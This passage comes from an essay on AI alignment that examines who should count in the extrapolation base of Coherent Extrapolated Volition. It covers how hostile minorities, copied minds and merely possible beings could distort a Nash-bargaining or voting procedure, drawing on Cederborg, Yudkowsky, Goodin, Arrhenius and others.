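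In Yudkowsky's example, the hostile 1 percent would double their share under this formula, but they would need to be about 9.5 percent of the base to take everything. Their rarity therefore protects everyone else better than the break-even share suggests, but only if *D* stays near 100. If the AI could devise a future 9,900 times as bad as a good one is good, 1 percent would be enough to take everything. Cederborg expects the worst futures to be very bad because a superintelligence would design them.

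The formula also assumes that the hostile members would accept harmless resources in place of harming others. Cederborg's fanatics want others punished, so any deal with them would have to include some suffering.

### How a broader base makes the danger greater

Some commenters on Cederborg's post doubted that real people would be so hostile after extrapolation. One guessed that nobody would be, because people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. Cederborg replied that, whichever group the designers choose, the rule gives the most influence to whoever turns out to be most determined to hurt others.

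If the optimistic guess about humans is right, it supports a human-only base more than a broad one. Humans share much of their psychology, so evidence about what reflection does to some of them is evidence about the rest, but it is weak evidence about minds with another origin. One reason Yudkowsky gives on Arbital for not including all sapient beings in the universe is that many might have volitions as alien as those of an ichneumon wasp, whose larvae feed on other insects.

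Yudkowsky's note also covers agents that don't hate anyone but whose ideal future happens to be terrible for others. A mind that wants a universe full of predators and terrified prey has the same bargaining advantage as a fanatic if that future is worth −100 to everyone else. A mind that would turn all matter into paperclips gets no such advantage, because it threatens only an empty future, worth 0.

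Digital minds built without the human imbalance between pain and pleasure might reduce the danger. If the worst future were only as bad for them as the best is good, *D* would be 1, and hostile members would have to make up half the base to make the fallback worthless. But for the humans in the same base, the worst future would still be much worse than the best is good.

Copying can push a hostile group past the break-even share. With 8 billion ordinary humans and *D* at 100, the group reaches that share at 80 million minds. A group of one million that doubled every month would pass that number after seven months. After ten months it would pass 9.5 percent of the base, enough to take everything under the Nash formula. It would take 13 months to outnumber humankind.

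A faction that isn't hostile itself could also use hostile minds for extortion. It could build minds that sincerely want everyone to suffer but would accept the faction getting all the resources instead. An AI that read their volitions could not dismiss the threat as a bluff.

The down-weighting assumption fails here in a different way from swamping. Under equal votes, a hostile 1 percent of the base could hardly stop the others from removing it. In the parliament, that 1 percent can influence the first bargain, which settles the whole future. The ordinary members could propose down-weighting in that bargain, but the hostile members could refuse any deal that reduced their influence.

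### Choosing another fallback

Designers could drop the lottery and let the majority decide. This would remove the hostile minority's threat but bring back the problem the lottery was meant to solve. Cederborg imagines that 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice to hurt the other 49 percent. In ordinary politics they probably wouldn't bother, because persecution might lead to civil war. A powerful AI could do it for them without loss or risk to them, so even a mild preference would be enough to make it happen.

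Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list other possible fallbacks, including one that gives every party its own worst available outcome. This would be even more dangerous than the lottery, because if talks failed, ordinary members would be certain to get a future worth −100 to them. The Nash formula would then give the hostile 1 percent all the resources.

Another possible fallback, if no agreement is reached, is for the AI to do nothing. If doing nothing were worth 0 to everyone, the hostile 1 percent would get just 1 percent of the resources. But people who are content with the present world could hold out for better terms, while people in agony would have to accept almost anything. If the base included farmed animals, their fallback would be life on a factory farm.

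A do-nothing fallback can also leave the AI unable to act, because bargaining solutions normally allow only deals that leave no party worse off than the fallback. Cederborg argues in his 2025 post that, with billions of people, every possible action makes things worse for someone, so this rule would permit nothing. He may underestimate how many people a powerful AI could compensate. But someone who cares only that heretics suffer would object to curing a disease that hurts them now, and would accept no harmless compensation. A wider base is more likely to include such a person.

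### A veto over what others want for you

Cederborg would give each person a say over which of other people's preferences about them count. Under his rule, the AI counts a preference about Steve, an ordinary member of the base, only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. The fanatics could therefore no longer vote to torment heretics, and drawing one of their ballots would at worst leave the others without resources. In Yudkowsky's example, the fallback would be worth 0.99, and the hostile 1 percent could demand only 1 percent.

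The AI would need to identify which preferences are about Steve. Almost any large decision affects him, and a fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment would save his soul. Cederborg thinks common-sense readings of the terms would stop the fanatics. He considers the protection necessary but not sufficient for a safe design, and concedes that it will often be unclear whether a proposal provides it.

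The rule also leaves out beings that are not in the base. It would stop someone from tormenting new minds to hurt Steve, but not someone who torments them for enjoyment. Designers could extend the veto to every new being, as Moret would extend votes, but they would again have to decide which beings qualify.

The rule has a more serious drawback when the base needs correcting. A wish to reduce a being's influence is a wish about that being, and it usually doesn't come from concern for its well-being. Read literally, Cederborg's rule would make the AI ignore such a wish unless the being approved, so every wrongly included being could veto a reduction in its own influence. Designers could exempt questions of voting power from the rule, but a hostile majority could then take away its victims' votes, though it still could not vote to torment them.

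Cederborg accepts that an AI with this rule would no longer implement CEV, because it wouldn't simply do what the group wants. Another commenter suggested weaker protections that might fit CEV better. People could have the AI erase all knowledge of them from other minds, and nobody would have to remain in a world they didn't consent to. Cederborg answered that the fanatics want all heretics punished, whether or not they remember any particular one, and would regard an AI that let heretics escape as unethical.

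### Leaving out wishes to harm

The simplest reply is to exclude the fanatics, or at least their wish to hurt people. The commenter who doubted that humans would be hostile on reflection also proposed this, but warned that once designers start excluding people, others may fight over who is excluded next, and such a war could be catastrophic. He thought fanatics were unpopular enough to exclude safely. The contributor check includes a similar exclusion, but only after contributors reject the first result.

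It may be hard to tell in advance who would want others harmed. Cederborg describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff, who both say they oppose all suffering. Todd means it. Jeff assumes that everyone would protect animals if they were better informed, and when he learns that many fully informed people would still eat meat, he decides that they deserve punishment. Nobody could tell the two apart in conversation, and before extrapolation Jeff himself might not know which he was. In the parliament, one person like Jeff could have more influence than many people like Todd.

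An AI that modelled both minds could tell them apart, but it would still need a definition of a wish to harm. A narrow definition, covering only those who value suffering for its own sake, would miss the mind that wants a universe of predators. A broad one might exclude people who want criminals punished, or even everyone who wants something that others would hate. By choosing the definition, designers would write part of their own morality into the initial dynamic, which CEV was meant to avoid.

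Excluding a wish is at least less drastic than excluding a being. A fanatic could keep a full vote on everything else, and if the designers excluded a wish by mistake, its holder would lose one preference instead of all their influence. But the designers would have to exclude the wish before the first bargain, because afterwards the hostile members could demand concessions in return for agreeing to it.

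## Including possible beings: when everyone who might exist has a say

The widest extrapolation base would include beings that humans will never meet and beings that may never exist. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers a base of all sapient beings that probably exist anywhere in the multiverse, a collection of universes that would include ours. If the multiverse is infinite, it may contain infinitely many such beings, so the proposal relies on a "measure", a rule that gives each part of the multiverse a weight, with the weights adding up to 100 percent.

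Yudkowsky gives three reasons against including all possible beings in the extrapolation base. Many of them might have volitions as alien as a parasitic wasp's. If including them is a good idea, the extrapolated volitions of living humans can still add them later. Possible beings are also not here to protest or withdraw their political support.

The political reason is irrelevant to whether such beings deserve a vote, and it would equally exclude anyone too weak to protest. The worry about alien wishes depends on how much weight strange minds have compared with humanlike ones, since an infinite multiverse could contain plenty of both. The best of the three reasons is that possible beings could be admitted later. Yudkowsky uses the same argument against including mammals, and it is even stronger here because humans would have almost none of the votes in a base that covered the multiverse.

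Although beings in other universes exist, an AI on Earth presumably can't affect them. Its decisions may, however, determine whether merely possible beings ever come to exist.

### From everyone affected to everyone possibly affected

An argument from democratic theory leads towards a very wide base. It starts from the all-affected principle, which would give a say to everyone a decision significantly affects. Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, illustrates the principle's appeal with Barsebäck, a nuclear plant that Sweden built just across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes would arguably have suffered most from a serious accident, but they had hardly any democratic influence over where the plant was built.

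Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) argues that the all-affected principle, taken literally, is incoherent. The voters' decision determines who is affected, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, gives an example in which one option would change only Anna's situation and the other only Ben's. If only those actually affected may vote, Anna alone should have voted if the first option wins, and Ben alone if the second does. Surely both should vote, because either option might win.

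Goodin therefore extends the vote to everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But someone also has to decide which options go on the ballot, and different options would affect different people. A dollar or an hour spent on one project could have gone to almost anything else. Goodin accepts the implication that, ideally, almost everyone on Earth would have a say in almost every decision. He admits that this is impractical and looks for arrangements that come close, such as international law that compensates people harmed by decisions made elsewhere.

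Goodin means living people who might be affected, not people who might exist. But his reasoning is hard to limit to the living when the decision determines who will exist.

Arrhenius thinks Goodin's conclusion goes too far even for living people. He would include only those with something at stake in the actual choice. Suppose one policy would give group X 10 units of benefit and take 10 from group Y, while another would give X 5 and leave Y as it is. Group Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, so it should have a vote, but a group that neither policy affects should not. Alternatively, designers could scale each person's influence by the probability that the decision affects them, which would give most people almost no influence over most decisions.

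In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the authority and capacity to make. These limits work well for a town council, which has few options and little foresight, but they exclude far fewer people when the decision-maker is an AI that could bring about almost any future and foresee many of the consequences.

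### Goodin's claim that extra voters do no harm

Goodin also argues that including too many voters is not a problem. He assumes that people vote according to their interests, so those with no interest in a decision will vote at random, and in large numbers their votes will cancel out. As Lagerspetz quotes him, "it makes no difference to the political outcome" if they have a vote. For Goodin, the only worry is leaving out someone whose interests the decision affects. Frazer reports in *Including the Unaffected* that Goodin therefore calls it "otiose", or pointless, to add "and only" to the rule that all affected people should vote.

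Goodin argues that wrongly included voters never have undue influence, so there is nothing to correct later. This is the closest that democratic theory comes to the down-weighting assumption, and it is a stronger claim.

Random votes don't always cancel out. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which a million unaffected people also vote. If the million vote at random, about half will choose each side, but rarely exactly half. The gap between the two sides is typically about the square root of the number of random voters, which here is 1,000 votes. Even if all 1,000 affected people agree, they will therefore lose about 16 percent of the time. If they split 600 to 400, the smaller side will win about 42 percent of the time.

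The problem gets worse as the number of unaffected voters grows. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate was 10²⁴ future people. If that many unaffected beings voted at random, the typical gap between the two sides would be a trillion votes, and 8 billion humans voting unanimously would get their way only 50.3 percent of the time.

Abstention by unaffected people would solve this. Frazer reports that the political theorist Frederick Whelan expected them to abstain, and Lagerspetz agrees that Goodin's own assumption implies they would. But Lagerspetz rejects that assumption, because people often vote from trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, or "nosy" preferences about how others should live. If Goodin were right, a large country could annex a small one without harming it, provided the small country's people kept their votes, and every demand for autonomy would be pointless. In reality,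 the small group could govern itself only as long as the majority happened not to care.

Beings in other universes would be almost perfect examples of unaffected voters, but extrapolation gives them no reason to abstain. The AI works out what each being would want if that being knew more, and a being that knew about Earth might have firm views about it. It might think that every galaxy should contain as much beauty as possible, or that no creature anywhere should eat another. Such a being would lose nothing if its preferred policy harmed Earth's inhabitants.

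Frazer also thinks the unaffected may have real opinions, but he sees this as a reason to include them. Courts already use judges and jurors with nothing at stake, because they don't have to struggle to be impartial. He would let such people help make laws too, if the affected people consented. This might be a good reason for humans to consult an alien who had no prior opinion about their affairs, but it doesn't justify giving aliens votes before any human has agreed. An alien with strong views about how every galaxy should look also wouldn't meet Frazer's definition of an unaffected person.

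### Counting beings that might exist

A more basic problem with including everyone who might exist is that there may be no correct way to count them. Suppose infinitely many possible beings want a red universe and infinitely many want a blue one. If the AI lists them in the order red, blue, red, blue, and so on, half of them seem to want red. If it lists them in the order red, blue, blue, red, blue, blue, and so on, only a third seem to, even though both lists include every being.

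Designers can't give infinitely many possible beings the same weight, however small. The total would be infinite if the weight were above zero and zero if it weren't, so some beings must count for more than others.

A finite limit wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose designers admit only minds that a computer could run from a program of at most *n* binary digits. There are 2ⁿ programs of exactly that length and 2ⁿ − 2 shorter ones. If the same proportion of programs are minds at every length, those with programs of exactly *n* digits have a slight majority. Raising the limit by one digit would give the majority to minds that had no vote before.

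Two weightings seem natural. One weights each being by the probability that it will exist, much as Arrhenius suggests for people who might be affected. The other favours simpler beings, halving a being's weight for every extra digit in its shortest description, a standard way to keep an infinite total finite. Suppose only five beings are possible, and they disagree about whether the AI should spend the stars' energy soon or save it for later.

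| Possible being | What it wants after extrapolation | Probability that it will exist | Digits in its shortest description | Weight by simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Spend | 50% | 4 | 1/16 |
| B | Spend | 40% | 4 | 1/16 |
| C | Save | 10% | 1 | 1/2 |
| D | Save | 10% | 2 | 1/4 |
| E | Save | 10% | 3 | 1/8 |

If the designers weight the possible beings by probability, spending wins with 75 percent of the total, but if they weight them by simplicity, saving wins with 87.5 percent. The beings and their wishes are the same in both cases, so the designers' choice of weighting decides the outcome. More knowledge or longer reflection would not change either result.

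Each weighting also requires further choices. The length of a description depends on the language used. In a language that describes A in one digit and C in four, the simplicity weighting would favour spending by 56 percent to 44. The probability that a being will exist depends on what the AI does, so weighting by probability is circular in the same way as using a base of future people.

Designers might prefer to weight beings by how much they have at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects the voter's interests. Someone must then define those interests. Lagerspetz recalls that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Supporters justified such systems partly by claiming that public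 decisions affected the rich more.

### Would opposed wishes cancel out?

The choice of weighting would matter less if the wishes of possible beings cancelled out. For every possible being that wants red galaxies, another wants anything but red. If each of their wishes had an equally weighted opposite, living humans would decide the outcome, however many possible beings were in the base.

But the balance would have to be extraordinarily exact. Let *W* be the total weight of the possible beings divided by that of the living, and let *d* be the lead of one side among the possible beings, as a share of their votes. That side defeats even a unanimous vote of the living when

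*W* × *d* > 1.

If possible beings together have a million times the weight of the living, a lead of just over one in a million among them is enough to outvote all of humankind. A split of 50.0001 percent to 49.9999 percent would produce a lead with twice humankind's weight.

Some wishes, such as a being's wish to exist, probably have no equally weighted opposite. By contrast, a wish for red galaxies and a wish for no red galaxies take about equally long to describe, so under a simplicity weighting they might nearly cancel. Evolution favours creatures that try to stay alive, so a weighting that favours beings likely to evolve would give most of the votes to beings that want to live. Beings that would rather not exist also have less reason to vote on the matter, since the AI can satisfy them by not creating them, whatever it does for everyone else.

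Suppose ten living people have one vote each, and possible beings have 1,000 votes between them. If 60 percent of the possible beings want to exist, they have 600 votes for using the world's resources to create new beings. Everyone else combined has only 410. The possible beings who want to exist disagree about which of them should live, just as the mammals disagree about which species should rule, but they all gain from taking resources away from the living.

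If there is room to create only 50 of the 600 possible beings, the other 550 will have voted but will never live. They will have helped take resources from ten real people without gaining anything themselves. Moret's rule would prevent this because it gives votes only to beings that exist when the AI decides.

### Do merely possible people have a claim?

All this assumes that an AI has some reason to count the wishes of beings that don't exist. Gustaf Arrhenius works out what would follow for future people in the opening paper of the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 4* (2021). He imagines that each possible future person has a guardian angel who votes for whatever is best for that person, with votes weighted in proportion to what the person has at stake. How the angel votes depends on whether existing can be better or worse for someone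 than never existing.

Suppose 100 living people must choose between two futures. In the first, they have 10 units of well-being each, and so do 1,000 new people. In the second, they have 1 unit each, and so do 20,000 different new people.

| Can existence benefit a person? | Weight for the first future | Weight for the second future | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10,900 | 20,000 | The second |
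| No | 900 | 0 | The first |

If existence can benefit people, the angels vote for their charges to exist, and the 20,000 barely happy people outvote everyone else. Arrhenius shows that this procedure always chooses the future with the greater total well-being, so it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one. If existence can't benefit anyone, the angels of people who would live in only one of the futures have nothing to vote for, and the living decide. Arrhenius says one could treat the first result as a reason to reject this way of representing future people, or as a new reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

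The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that the interests of merely possible people count, and that only weightier interests can override them. In *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975), he extended the golden rule to say that we should do to others what we are glad others did to us. Most of us are glad that our parents conceived us and that nobody ended the pregnancy. Hare concluded that, other things equal, we have a reason to bring into existence people whose lives would be like ours. He did not think this meant everyone must have as many children as possible, because more people can leave less for each of them.

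Many philosophers disagree. In their introduction to the collection containing Arrhenius's *Can the person affecting restriction solve the problems in population ethics?* (2009), Melinda Roberts and David Wasserman write that few of us believe we can wrong those we never bring into existence, although we clearly owe something to people who will exist. Tännsjö goes further and denies that we can affect people who will live several generations from now, except those covered by our ordinary concern for close descendants. On his view, the all-affected principle would not require anyone to include these distant people.

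Simon Knutsson holds that we never have a reason to create a being for its own sake, but that its future suffering counts against creating it. On his view, an angel representing a being who would suffer could vote against creating it, while an angel representing a being who would be happy would have no reason to vote for creating it. The angels would cast nine votes against a plan to create a billion happy people and nine miserable ones, and none in favour. This could protect possible beings from terrible lives without letting the others demand existence.

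Designers might instead ask what possible people would agree to in a hypothetical contract. In the best-known version, John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Parfit saw a problem with using this method to decide who should exist. If the parties know that they will exist whatever they choose, they can ignore how their choice affects anyone it prevents from existing. He compared this to men choosing principles that disadvantage women, knowing that they are men. But he also denied that the parties can coherently suppose that they may never exist. A person can imagine a history in which they were never born, but anyone deliberating about what to choose already exists.

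The AI could model a mind that will never live and extrapolate what it would choose, but this may not avoid this difficulty. If the model is detailed enough, the mind may exist while the AI runs it, and it would then have interests of its own. If the model is less detailed, the AI is predicting what someone would want if they existed. Hare would treat that prediction as evidence of a claim, but someone who denies that merely possible people have claims could accept the prediction and still give them no vote.

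### Who could change the weights?

Suppose designers chose the simplicity weighting for the five possible beings, and someone later proposed weighting them by probability instead. The three beings that want to save energy would lose control of the result, so they could use their 87.5 percent of the vote to reject the change. If the designers had started with the probability weighting, the two that want to spend energy could use their 75 percent to reject a switch to the simplicity weighting. Either weighting, if chosen first, would win more than two-thirds of a vote counted using that weighting.

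New facts wouldn't necessarily help. If an AI discovered that it had misjudged the probability that B would exist, it could correct B's weight, but no discovery about B could show whether beings should be weighted by probability. Reviewers also couldn't show that a being was wrongly included because it never came to exist, since this base is meant to include such beings.

Designers who are unsure which weighting to use could average the two. With equal confidence in each, saving energy wins by 56 percent to 44. Spending wins only if they give the probability weighting more than 60 percent of their confidence. The possible beings can't settle how much confidence each weighting deserves by voting, because the designers would first have to decide how much each vote counted.

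A check from outside the base could still work. Yudkowsky's contributors could reject the result, and the AI would then start again from living humans. Or living humans, once extrapolated, could choose the weighting before any possible being had a vote. This is close to Yudkowsky's suggestion that humans can include other sapient beings later if that turns out to be a good idea. But humans who had thought that carefully about how much possible beings matter could act on their conclusions directly, without giving those beings votes.
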